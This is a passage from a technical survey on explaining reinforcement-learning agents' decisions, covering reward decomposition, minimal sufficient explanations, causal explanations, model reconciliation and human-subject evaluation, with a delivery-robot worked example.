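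The bars improved accuracy in both studies. The evidence was stronger for Ms. Pac-Man (p < 0.001) than for the motorway (p between 0.014 and 0.018). People who saw the bars gave more correct answers than people who watched videos of the agent's most important moments, but they were not more confident or satisfied.

Ms. Pac-Man also shows why it is better to display values than rewards. A normal pill earns 1, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20. But the maze contains so many normal pills that an agent trained with these rewards valued them most. Somebody who saw only the rewards would probably have guessed that it valued them least.

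Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored reward decomposition. Participants had to compare the agent's priorities, and the bars displayed them almost directly. The result is good evidence that people can read the bars, but it doesn't show that the bars would help an owner decide when to overrule her robot.

### The fewest sentences that justify an action

A Q-value can also be split by how often the agent expects to receive each reward. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, used this to generate explanations in words. Let λ(s') be the expected discounted number of visits to state s' when the agent starts in s_0 and follows policy π. It satisfies

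λ(s') = [1 if s' = s_0, otherwise 0] + γ Σ_s T(s, π(s), s') λ(s).

The value of the starting state is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward the agent receives there. For the robot with a low battery, the expected visits are:

| Outcome | Recharge now | Work now |
|---|---|---|
| Working steps (reward 4) | 6.21 | 3.79 |
| Recharges (reward −1) | 3.79 | 1.71 |
| Steps spent stranded (reward 0) | 0 | 4.50 |

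Each column adds up to 10, the effective horizon. Because the visits are discounted, 6.21 is the number of working steps the owner would expect if the task had a 10% chance of ending after every step, not the number she would count.

Khan and colleagues turn each row into a sentence by filling in a template. The sentence gives the action, the outcome and the expected number of visits, and may add that this number is the highest or lowest for any action. A model with many rewards could produce a long list of sentences, so the method looks for the smallest set that proves the action is best.

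To test a set of sentences, the method assumes the worst about everything they leave out. If E is the set of outcomes they mention and r_min is the lowest possible reward, the explanation is worth

V_E = Σ_{i in E} λ_i r_i + Σ_{j not in E} λ_j r_min.

The set is sufficient if V_E is higher than the Q-value of every other action. Mentioning outcome i raises V_E by λ_i (r_i − r_min), so the method adds the outcomes with the largest increases first and stops once the set is sufficient.

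For the robot, r_min is −1. With no sentences, V_E is 10 × (−1) = −10, which is below the 13.47 for working. Mentioning the working steps raises V_E to 6.21 × 4 + 3.79 × (−1) = 21.03, so one sentence is enough. From it, the owner learns that recharging is likely to lead to about 6.21 working steps.

The rest of the sentence is less helpful. In their implementation, Khan and colleagues describe an outcome as more frequent than under any other action only if it is at least twice as frequent as under the next one. The figures for working steps here are 6.21 for recharging and 3.79 for the next action, so the template produces the wording "as high as any other action", even though recharging's figure is 64% higher.

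The explanation also leaves out stranding, because mentioning it would add nothing to V_E. Recharging never leads to stranding while the robot follows its policy, so λ for stranding is 0. The same is true of any disaster that the best action avoids completely. Khan and colleagues argue that dead ends are implicit in the explanation, but an owner who wants to know what the robot is avoiding would have to work it out herself.

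The method was tested on two models. The first advises students at the University of Waterloo on which two optional courses to take in each of three terms. It has 117.4 million states, and its transition probabilities come from the records of 14,000 students. One sentence was enough to explain the recommended action in 134 of 182 starting states, and the other 48 needed two. The second model prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, and its explanations never needed more than six of 19 possible sentences. Explanations were longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In the course model, the second-best action had on average 46% of the best action's value when one sentence was enough, and 81% when two were needed.

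In a user study, 37 computer science students each rated three of these explanations. In 59% of the 111 ratings, students said they could understand the explanation without further information, and in 71% they said it helped with the decision. Students initially disagreed with 26 of the recommendations and changed their minds about nine of them after reading the explanation. In 69% of cases, they wanted more information, mostly about things missing from the model, such as their interests and career plans.

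These are opinions, and the study didn't test whether the students understood the recommendations or chose better courses. Its most useful finding may be the list of factors missing from the model, which the explanations helped students notice. The method can't fix such omissions. Khan, Poupart and Black acknowledge in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* that it can justify an action given the transitions and rewards, but can't show that these are correct.

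### One value, several possible futures

People often explain an action by what the person meant to achieve. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations are of this kind. A Q-value is a poor basis for such an explanation because very different futures can have the same value. For example, a robot that earned a reward of 2.103 at every step forever would also have a value of 21.03.

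Yau and colleagues proved that expected futures cannot in general be recovered from Q-values. In their example, an agent can go up or down, and either route leads to a final reward of 2 if the agent then chooses correctly. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, and the starting state also has a value of 2, so nobody can tell from these values alone which route the agent will take.

The proof applies to somebody who has only the Q-values. A planner with the full transition table can calculate the expected visits afterwards, as in the robot's table above. An agent that learned by Q-learning has no such table, so Yau and colleagues record the visits during training. For each state and action, the agent keeps a list H(s, a) of how often it expects to visit every pair of state and action in the future. They call this list a belief map. Whenever the agent updates Q(s, a), it also updates

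H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s', a*) − H(s, a)],

where 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the current pair and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s'. This is the Q-learning update with a visit in place of the reward.

If both H and Q start at zero, multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and summing the results gives exactly the Q-value, even while the agent is still learning. For example, if the robot's first experience is a recharge with a reward of −1, and α is 0.1, H records 0.1 recharges and the Q-value becomes −0.1. Every later update changes the sum and the Q-value by the same amount. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action.

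The robot's fully learned map fills in the missing part of the explanation by showing that working now leads to 4.50 discounted steps spent stranded, while recharging leads to none. The owner can subtract the map for one action from the map for the other to see how the two futures differ.

Yau and colleagues used the maps to diagnose a blackjack agent that had learned from a small, fixed set of games. The agent stopped taking cards too early, and its map showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21. Simulating its future games would not have revealed this overestimate, because a simulation shows what will happen rather than what the agent learned to expect. In a taxi task, the maps for the two best actions showed two equally good routes.

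The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, whose starting values are random. The maps also become hard to store and read when there are many states. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to a few concepts that people understand, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of visits to individual states.

Splitting the value by time step also separates futures. The table gives the expected discounted reward at each step, assuming that after the first action the robot recharges whenever its battery is low.

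| Step | Recharge now | Work now | Total so far, recharge | Total so far, work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.60 | −0.45 | 2.60 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.62 | 3.82 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 5.82 | 5.72 |
| All later steps | 15.21 | 7.75 | 21.03 | 13.47 |

Working is ahead for three steps, and recharging overtakes it on the fourth. This may be the most useful answer for an owner who suspects her robot is wasting time, because she learns from it how long she has to wait for the benefit. It would not help with Yau and colleagues' example, where both routes give the same reward at the same time.

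### Finding what would have changed the action

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) instead look for the parts of the model that, if different, would have changed the action. They represent the planner's calculation as a structural causal model, a set of variables and equations that describe how some variables determine others. Rewards and transition probabilities determine the values, which determine the actions.

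The simplest kind of cause is a variable that would change the action if it alone changed. A variable can also be a cause when another variable would have led to the same action. Suppose a robot recharges whenever its battery is low or there is a storm, and today both are true. Changing the battery level alone makes no difference, because the robot would still recharge in the storm. But in clear weather it would recharge with a low battery and work with a full one, so the low battery still counts as a cause.

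Nashed and colleagues build on a measure that gives a variable a responsibility score of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other variables that have to change before it makes a difference. A variable that makes a difference on its own scores 1, and the low battery in the storm scores 1/2. Their algorithm, MeanRESP, averages scores of this kind over many possible changes.

The same framework can produce four types of explanation. For the delivery robot, solving the Bellman equations with different numbers gives these answers:

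| Type | Why the robot recharges |
|---|---|
| Current state | Its battery is low. With a full battery it would work. |
| Rewards | A recharge has a penalty of only 1. Above about 4.63, it would work. |
| Transitions | Working has a 0.5 risk of stranding it. Below about 0.10, it would work. |
| Future states | It will have a full battery on the next step. |

Reward decomposition and minimal sufficient explanations both explain actions through rewards, whereas a causal explanation can name the risk of stranding directly, because that risk is a transition probability. The threshold also shows where a disagreement might come from. An owner who thinks the risk is 0.05 would be right, by her own figures, to want the robot to work, so she needs an explanation that corrects her estimate of the risk. The next section covers such corrections.

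In one of Nashed and colleagues' examples, a robot travels towards several goals and can stop for repairs. When a repair had a penalty of 1, the rewards at two of the goals were causes of its decision to turn left. When a repair earned a reward of 2, one of those rewards was no longer a cause, because the robot would stay in one place to collect the repair reward repeatedly and never reach that goal. A designer who expected the goal to matter would have good reason to check the reward function.

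The exact calculation becomes impractical because the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of variables. A faster version tests a random sample of combinations, so it can miss some causes, but every cause it reports meets the definition. Explanations based on future states pick the most influential states by a separate rule of thumb, so they lack the theoretical basis of the other three types.

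About 200 people ranked explanations of a simulated car's behaviour, and they preferred causal explanations to earlier ones of the same type, including those from a version of Khan and colleagues' method. The rankings measure what people like, which may differ from what helps them. Nashed and colleagues point out that none of these methods can explain the outcome of an action. They can explain why the robot took a risk, but not why its battery ran out that day.

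### What the agent would do next

When the owner asks "why not work?", she may mean working once or working every time the battery is low. Working once is worth 13.47, and compared with that, recharging gains 9.66 in deliveries and loses 2.09 in charging. Working every time is worth 7.27, all from deliveries, and compared with that, recharging gains 17.56 in deliveries and loses 3.79 in charging.

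Khan and colleagues compare actions by assuming the agent returns to its optimal policy afterwards. An explanation should therefore state what the agent would do after the alternative action. Nashed and colleagues' framework could go further by letting a user fix the agent's actions in chosen states and ask for the best action given those restrictions, but they did not test this.

### When the values are wrong

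The agent in Anderson and colleagues' study almost never attacked its own side after training, yet its Q-values included large penalties for doing so. The cause was its learning algorithm, SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent follows while it is learning. During training, the agent sometimes attacked friendly forts at random to explore. Its Q-values therefore included penalties for future random attacks, even though the random attacks stopped when training ended.

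The delivery robot could have the same problem. Suppose that, while learning, it experiments by working instead of recharging one time in ten when its battery is low. SARSA would then give recharging a delivery value of 22.39 instead of 24.83, because some later experiments would strand the robot. The value an owner saw after training would still include losses that could no longer happen.

Eight of the 124 participants in Anderson and colleagues' study noticed the exaggerated penalties, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Explaining an action through the agent's own numbers can therefore expose an error that a more flattering explanation might have hidden. But about half of the participants saw the bars, and most of them did not notice the error. An explanation that describes the agent's values accurately can still mislead someone who assumes those values are right.

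### Agents without values

Many language models don't learn values that could be used to explain their actions. Yang and colleagues' survey found that methods without a critic, such as GRPO, dominate current training, and that value-based methods remain largely unexplored. A model trained without a critic gives every possible next token a probability, but it doesn't estimate the reward that each token would lead to.

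One could estimate those values afterwards by having the model finish the text many times from each alternative and comparing the average rewards. If 60 of 100 completions are correct after one reasoning step and 30 of 100 after another, the first step's estimated value is 0.3 higher. Yang and colleagues describe training methods that score reasoning steps this way, and cite a finding that the scores are often less accurate than human labels.

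The delivery robot recharges because 21.03 is larger than 13.47, so splitting those numbers explains its choice. A language model without a critic never compares such numbers when it writes, so even perfect estimates could show that a step was good but not why the model took it.

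## Explaining behaviour by correcting a person's model of the task

A breakdown of the robot's values helps only people who accept the numbers used to calculate them. Someone who underestimates the risk of the robot getting stranded needs that estimate corrected first.

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two reasons why a person might find an agent's behaviour confusing. She may misunderstand the task, or she may know all the facts but be unable to work out their consequences. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) calls help with the consequences inference reconciliation. Reward decomposition and Khan and colleagues' sentences provide this help. *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler* (Sreedharan et al., 2025) provides it by simplifying the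 model. Model reconciliation instead corrects false beliefs about the task. If an employee's model has the same risk, rewards and discount factor as the robot's and recharging still surprises her, she needs help with the calculation rather than a correction.

### Two employees who need different messages

Tathagata Chakraborti and three co-authors introduced model reconciliation in 2017 for classical planning, where every action has a known outcome. Sreedharan and colleagues extended it to discounted MDPs by representing the person's understanding of the task as a second MDP. This MDP has the same states and actions as the agent's, but its transitions, rewards and discount factor may differ. The person expects the agent to follow a policy that is optimal in her MDP, and any other behaviour surprises her.

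Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, watch the delivery robot recharge when its battery is low. Ana thinks the risk of stranding is 0.05. Ben knows the risk is 0.5 but assumes the robot uses a discount factor of 0.5. The table gives the value of each action when the battery is low, assuming the best choices afterwards.

| Model | Risk of stranding | γ | Work | Recharge | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
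| Robot | 0.5 | 0.9 | 13.47 | 21.03 | recharge |
| Ana | 0.05 | 0.9 | 27.59 | 25.86 | work |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.33 | 2.56 | work |

Both employees expect the robot to work, so both are surprised. Ana needs to hear that half of all trips on a low battery leave the robot stranded. Ben already knows this, but he underestimates the weight the robot gives to later rewards. He needs to hear that a reward ten steps away gets about a third of its full weight, not the thousandth he assumed.

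Ana is wrong about a fact, but Ben may want something different from the robot's designer. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, handle this by separating a person's own model of the task from her estimate of the robot's model. An explanation corrects only the estimate. Ben can therefore learn why the robot recharges and still think it should work, perhaps because he expects the city to withdraw its permit soon. In that case, he should argue with the owner about the discount factor.

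### Complete and minimal explanations

Sreedharan and colleagues define an explanation as a set of model parameters, such as one action's transition probabilities or the discount factor. Giving the explanation replaces the person's values for those parameters with the agent's. The explanation is complete if the agent's policy is optimal in the person's updated model. A complete explanation is minimal if no other requires less communication. Revealing every parameter always gives a complete explanation, but it could overwhelm the person.

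A third employee, Carla, has three false beliefs. She thinks that the risk of stranding is 0.05, that the discount factor is 0.5, and that each recharge earns a reward of 2 instead of −1. These are the values she would calculate for a low battery after learning some of the facts:

| Facts Carla learns | Work | Recharge | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.62 | 5.94 | work |
| recharge reward | 7.62 | 2.94 | work |
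| risk | 5.40 | 5.60 | recharge |
| discount factor | 31.71 | 32.41 | recharge |
| risk, recharge reward | 5.33 | 2.56 | work |
| discount factor, recharge reward | 27.59 | 25.86 | work |
| risk, discount factor | 18.59 | 32.41 | recharge |
| all three | 13.47 | 21.03 | recharge |

The risk and the discount factor are each a complete explanation on their own. Both are also minimal if explanations are compared by their number of messages. But both rely on Carla's false belief that recharging earns money. If she later learns the true recharge reward, she will again expect the robot to work, even though everything she has learned is true.

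Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati call an explanation monotonic if no further facts about the agent's model can invalidate it. The shortest monotonic explanation for Carla consists of the risk and the discount factor. A designer who expects her to keep learning about the robot should probably tell her both.

An algorithm can find a minimal explanation by starting from the person's model and trying larger and larger sets of corrections until the agent's policy becomes optimal. Each set it tries requires solving another MDP, and the number of possible sets doubles with every additional difference between the two models. The search may also find several explanations of the same length, as it does for Carla. Chakraborti and colleagues cite a study in which people valued such theoretically equivalent explanations differently, so length alone isn't enough to decide which one to give.

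### Explaining a policy or an observed run

The definition above covers a whole policy, including what the agent would do in states the person may never see. An employee who has only watched the robot for an hour needs an explanation only of the behaviour they saw. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation of observed behaviour complete if, after it, some optimal policy in the person's model produces that behaviour with probability above a small threshold δ.

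If Ana watches the robot while its battery is full, she needs no explanation, because a charged robot works in both her model and the robot's. She needs one only when she sees it recharge. A policy explanation would have to include the risk from the beginning. This makes sense if she has to approve the policy in advance, but otherwise she may never ask about the risk.

The threshold δ matters because behaviour also depends on luck. The probability that a robot's battery stays full for ten working steps in a row is about 0.001. If δ were 0.01, no set of true facts could explain this run. In the published version of the paper, Sreedharan and colleagues set δ to zero, so any possible run of an optimal policy counts as explained.

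The robot could also avoid surprising Ana by doing what she expects. Sreedharan and colleagues measure how surprising a policy is by the value it appears to lose in the person's model. In Ana's model, a charged robot is worth 29.84 if it always works and 24.48 if it recharges when low, so the robot's policy has a score of 5.36. Always working, as she expects, would reduce the score to zero but would also reduce the robot's true value from 24.48 to 13.22. Explaining the risk to her takes only one sentence and avoids that loss. Conforming may be better when an explanation would take a lot of effort and the expected policy is nearly as good.

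### Predicting surprise when beliefs are unknown

So far the designer has known exactly what each employee believes. In practice, people can rarely write down their transition probabilities, and a model learned from their answers may not match how they think. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting what will surprise a person instead of reconstructing her MDP.

One example is a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a chute. It sometimes detours to a station where it can recharge and where it must take fragile boxes for inspection. A new employee doesn't understand the detour. Telling her that the station recharges batteries won't help if she believes the battery is full, so she may need facts about something other than the detour itself.

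The method uses a labelling model, L. Its inputs are one observed step (a state, an action and the next state) and a set M of messages the person has received. Its output is 1 if it predicts that she will find the step understandable and 0 if it predicts that she won't. To train it, the designer shows steps and random sets of messages to people with similar beliefs and records their answers. The agent then chooses the messages that minimise

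C(M) + α Σ_i [1 − L(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, M)],

where C(M) is the cost of the messages and α is the cost of each step that remains surprising.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for each message and 0.5 for each surprising step, and Ana has watched the delivery robot recharge three times. The total penalty is 1.5 if the agent says nothing, 1 if it tells her the risk, and 2.5 if it tells her the discount factor, because she would still be surprised. The agent should tell her the risk. After only one recharge, the penalty for saying nothing would be 0.5, so the agent should stay silent.

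Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people's reactions are regular enough to learn. They recruited 45 people online and taught them the same basic facts about the warehouse. The participants then watched eight runs in which the robot had a full battery and a fragile box. They received seven messages in random order, one before each run after the first. The researchers removed seven people who found nothing surprising in the first run and trained a decision tree on the labels from the other 38. Its average score in cross-validation, which tests a model on data held out from training, was 0.935.

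That score is less impressive than it looks because only about 7% of the labels in one test set described by Sreedharan and colleagues marked a step as surprising. A model that never predicted surprise would have been right about 93% of the time. They report precision and recall of 0.96 but don't specify which label these figures describe. If the figures describe the unsurprising steps, the model missed about half of the surprising ones.

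The individual predictions are more informative. The model predicted that the detour would puzzle people who had received no explanation, and that telling them only that fragile boxes need inspection at the station would be enough. People could apparently infer that this box was fragile. The formally minimal explanation was longer because its definition doesn't allow for listeners inferring missing facts. The study didn't test the model's recommended messages on new people.

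The method assumes that people judge each step using the same state as the agent. If an employee also tracks which places the robot has visited, her reaction depends on more than a single step. In a simulation of such a case, a model that labelled whole sequences reached 80% accuracy.

The calculation also does not require the messages to be true. Telling Ana that the risk is 0.9 would make her expect recharging just as effectively as telling her the correct figure. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this "troubling" similarity between useful explanations and lies. The labelling model does not exclude false messages, but a designer can do so by allowing only true statements in the list of possible messages.

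### Adapting to different types of user

Now suppose the robot knows that it is talking to Ana or Ben but not which. It could send both messages. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati call an explanation conformant if it works for every model the person might have, but such an explanation tells everybody facts they already know. The robot could instead ask the person what they think the risk is and choose its message accordingly, provided the person can answer such questions.

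Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, infer the type from people's reactions. Their system first has to discover which types exist:

1. Collect labels from several observers, asking which steps each would find understandable after receiving various messages.
2. Train a labelling model for each observer, and use it to find the smallest set of messages that would make all the observed steps understandable.
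3. Group observers who need similar messages.
4. Count the disagreements in each group, which are cases where two members label the same step differently after the same messages. Add groups until another one no longer reduces the total much.
5. Combine the data in each group and train one labelling model per type.

When a new person arrives, the system treats her type as the hidden part of a POMDP's state. At each point it can send a message or move on to the next step of the robot's run. Her labels are the observations it uses to update its belief about her type. Suppose she is equally likely to be of Ana's type or Ben's, and the labelling models are right 98% of the time. If the system sends the message about risk and she is still surprised, the probability that she is of Ben's type rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and the system can send the discount factor next.

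With Ana and Ben, trying one message at a time averages 1.5 messages and 0.5 surprising steps, ignoring labelling errors. The conformant explanation takes two messages and leaves no surprising steps, so the two approaches tie if a message and a surprise count equally against them. Trying one message at a time does better when different steps surprise different types, because the first surprise then reveals a lot about which type is watching.

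In Soni and colleagues' main example, a rescue robot evacuates a victim under a supervisor who is one of five types, each with two false beliefs. For instance, one type thought it was bad to pick up a first-aid kit or cross a fence, while another thought it was bad to refuel or drive through a puddle. In simulations that weighted messages and surprises equally, a system that knew the supervisor's type had an average total cost of 1.73. The cost was 0.93 higher for the adaptive system and 12.06 higher for a system that used one labelling model for everybody.

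The adaptive system in this comparison used a shortcut called QMDP, which averages the value of each message over the possible types as if the person's type would become known at the next step. It therefore never chooses a message just to gain information. It did about as well as a slower method that looked ahead, probably because people's labels reveal their type anyway.

Soni and colleagues then compared personalised and conformant explanations in a study of 40 people, with 20 in each group. Participants labelled each of the rescue robot's steps as expected or unexpected, and afterwards took a quiz on four statements about the task.

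| Measure (average) | Personalised | Conformant | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 100.9 seconds | 120.5 seconds | 0.04 |
| Steps still unexplained at the end | 0.65 | 1.45 | 0.032 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 3.45 | 2.6 | 0.024 |

The most interesting result is from the quiz, which tested the facts that each participant's own type needed. The conformant explanations were designed to cover every type, and people who received these explanations seem to have retained less of what mattered to them, despite getting more information. But the evidence is modest, because none of the results has a p-value below about 0.017, the threshold that a common correction for testing three measures would require.

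The study also made personalisation easier than it would be in practice. The researchers assigned each participant to a type, taught her that type's false beliefs, and told her to update them whenever the robot explained something. The labelling models came from simulated observers, who each provided about 1,000 labels, and the researchers assumed that the grouping had worked perfectly. The results support sending people only the facts they lack if the system already has good models of the possible types. They don't show that real supervisors fall into a few types, or that a system could discover those types from human answers.

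### Whether people reason as if they were solving an MDP

All of these methods, except for the labelling model's final predictions, assume that a person expects whatever is optimal in her own model. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati acknowledge that people aren't perfectly rational, but describe studies in which the explanations still worked. In one, participants checked the plans of a simulated robot moving through a building and could ask for details missing from their map. Most correctly judged whether the plans were valid and optimal. When other participants explained plans themselves and tried to keep their explanations short, most gave minimal complete ones. As *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes, this evidence comes from classical planning problems drawn as maps. A discount factor is harder to see on a map than a blocked corridor.

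Some support also comes from psychology. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) cites studies in which people infer others' goals much as a Bayesian planner would, by asking which goal would make the observed actions sensible. But the match was imperfect in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018), where people guessed what product an agent was trying to make from the parts it collected. A full planning model's answers had a correlation of 0.765 with theirs, and the agreement was weaker for more complex tasks.

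People also seem to allow for bad planning when they infer an agent's goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) showed participants agents that sometimes planned only a short way ahead, including one that left itself unable to reach the gem it wanted. A model of a planner with limited foresight matched participants' guesses about the goal better than a Boltzmann model, in which the agent knows the value of every action but chooses somewhat randomly.

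The Boltzmann model is nevertheless a common replacement for perfect rationality. *Explicable Policy Search* uses noisy rationality to describe what an observer expects, but notes that this may not describe people perfectly. Under the Boltzmann model, actions can be more or less surprising. If Ana expects each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value, she gives recharging a probability of about 0.15 before she learns the true risk and more than 0.999 afterwards.

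A more basic challenge is that some people may predict an agent's actions by remembering what it did in similar situations, without planning at all. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They showed 147 people examples of an agent's choices, then asked them to predict its actions in new states. Some saw an agent prescribe drugs in a disguised simulation of HIV treatment, and others saw one move across a grid of coloured tiles.

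| Measure | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described matching similar cases | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring goals or rewards | one person | 27% |
| Average accuracy, examples chosen for matching | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Average accuracy, examples chosen for inferring rewards | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy from random guessing | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the treatment task, almost nobody reasoned from rewards, and people did significantly better with examples chosen to suit matching. On the grid, the type of example made no significant difference. People who described inferring rewards there had an accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.27 for those who described matching. The contrast between tasks is large, although these categories depend on participants' own accounts, and many accounts of the grid task were too vague to classify. Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity may explain the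 contrast. People can also easily picture the result of moving one tile but not of prescribing a drug, which seems relevant.

Some participants in the grid task thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions had said that only colour mattered. They were using a different state representation from the agent's, whereas model reconciliation for MDPs assumes that the two are the same.

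An employee who predicts the delivery robot's behaviour by matching it to past cases will expect it to recharge once she has seen it do so a few times, whatever she believes about the risk. Telling her the risk may not change her predictions. Further examples would help her more, but she couldn't use them to predict what the robot would do with a safer battery.

### When one correction changes other beliefs

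Model reconciliation also assumes that a person who learns one fact changes only one parameter, but experiments on belief revision suggest that people change more. In *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), people who received an explanation for an inconsistency changed more than one belief on average. In the three user studies in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), people consistently preferred revisions guided by an explanation, even when a smaller change would have removed the inconsistency.

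This could make a formally complete explanation fail. Suppose Ana learns that half of the robot's trips on a low battery strand it, and she concludes that the robot is unreliable and that half of its trips on a full battery strand it too. In her new model, working is worth 7.27 whatever the battery level, while recharging is worth only −1 + 0.9 × 7.27 = 5.55, so she still expects the robot to work. A better message would add that trips on a full battery are safe, even though she believed this before the explanation.

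Recent work uses conversation to try to find out what people believe. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect users of assistive robots to provide their whole mental model. It uses a language model to predict, from the user's question and the robot's own data, where the user's model differs from the robot's. Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, extend explanations to the designer's goals, which a user may also misunderstand.

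*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) drops the assumption that the robot's model is correct. In its framework, either the person or the robot can start a conversation about a mismatch, and both models can change. This is a sensible precaution for the delivery robot, because its 0.5 risk of stranding might be an estimate from old records. If the true risk were as low as Ana thinks, the robot's table would need correcting.

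## Testing whether an explanation helped

Ana could say she now understands why the robot recharges and still send it out on a low battery the next morning. The owner cares about that decision, but most research on explanations tests neither what people say nor what they do. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, of which only 128, or 0.7%, included any kind of human study.

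### What each measure misses

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should test whether an explanation changes what people do, rather than rely only on people's opinions of it. The right measure depends on the purpose. A developer debugging an agent may need to predict its actions, identify its goal or find out why it failed, while someone working alongside it needs to get a job done.

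| Measure | What a good score shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | The person can anticipate the agent | The reason for the action, and any plan that takes hundreds of steps |
| Identifying the goal | The person knows what the agent is working towards | Whether she could predict or correct a particular action |
| Finding the cause of a failure | The person can tell what went wrong | Whether she would have noticed the failure herself |
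| Completing a task | The person does better work | Whether she needed the explanation to do it |
| Reported satisfaction or trust | People like the explanation and may use it | Whether they learned anything, and whether the agent deserves the trust |

An employee who predicts the delivery robot's behaviour from past cases would do just as well if the designer had given it a reward of 1 for each recharge and nothing for deliveries, because that robot would also recharge whenever its battery was low. She would discover the difference only if the robot could also recharge on a full battery. The original robot would then keep delivering, while the other would keep recharging.

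People can be highly satisfied with an explanation and learn very little from it. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), an agent explained decisions about Social Security to people who knew little about it. Their satisfaction was only weakly related to their test scores, and they also reported being satisfied with placebo explanations. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues warned early about such ratings in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), and also about tasks that stand in for the decision people have to make.

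### Identifying the agent's goal

An MDP agent chooses each action to increase its return, so a person can understand the reason for one action and still misunderstand the agent's goal. Testing whether people understand an agent's reasons is usually difficult because nobody has a list of right answers. The goal does have a known right answer, because the designer specified it as a reward function before training. Researchers can train several agents in the same environment with different rewards, show people an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and ask which goal it has.

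Marking people's answers against the training reward is fair only if the agent has learned to pursue that reward and the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, for example, have the same optimal policy.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used this method to compare four kinds of explanation (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, using Q-learning with a neural network:

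- Eat dots: a reward of 1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: a reward of 1 for each pill and each ghost.
- Survive: a reward of 0.5 for every step the agent stays alive.
- Lose a life: a reward of −0.5 for every step it stays alive, so it does best by dying quickly.

Towers and colleagues included the last goal, which makes no sense to a human player, because developers also need to recognise irrational behaviour. They recruited 100 people online, and each person answered four questions about each kind of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The "when confident" column covers only answers that participants marked as confident or very confident.

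| What participants saw | Accuracy | Accuracy when confident | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| A description and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| A sentence naming its next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map of what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

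Only the video worked for all four goals, though accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The reward description did well only on losing a life, at 50.5%. That was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus sign. Saliency maps consistently misled people, and the most popular answer for every goal was wrong.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38% of those answers were right, compared with 31% of the rest. Confidence tended to rise with accuracy for the videos, but for the sentence naming the next action, the most confident answers were right only 21% of the time. Participants rated their understanding of that sentence almost as highly as that of the video, although their accuracy with it was close to chance.

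The study had no group without explanations, though the sentence naming the next action is close to no explanation. The study also doesn't show why the videos worked. People may have learned the goal just by watching the agent play, in which case random clips might have worked as well as clips of similar situations. A group that watched random clips would have settled this.

### Showing what would have happened instead

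Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested videos of the action the agent didn't take. Their method, COViz, makes a simulated agent take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy for seven more steps. The video shows this beside what the agent actually did. COViz selects the situations where the agent's value estimates for the two final states differ most.

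Chance would complicate this for the delivery robot. If it works on a low battery instead of recharging, half of the simulations end the first step with a stranded robot, which is worth 24.48 less than a charged one. The other half end that step with the battery still low, which is worth 3.45 less than a full charge. Choosing videos by the largest gap in value would favour those of stranded robots, and the owner might conclude that working on a low battery always ends badly.

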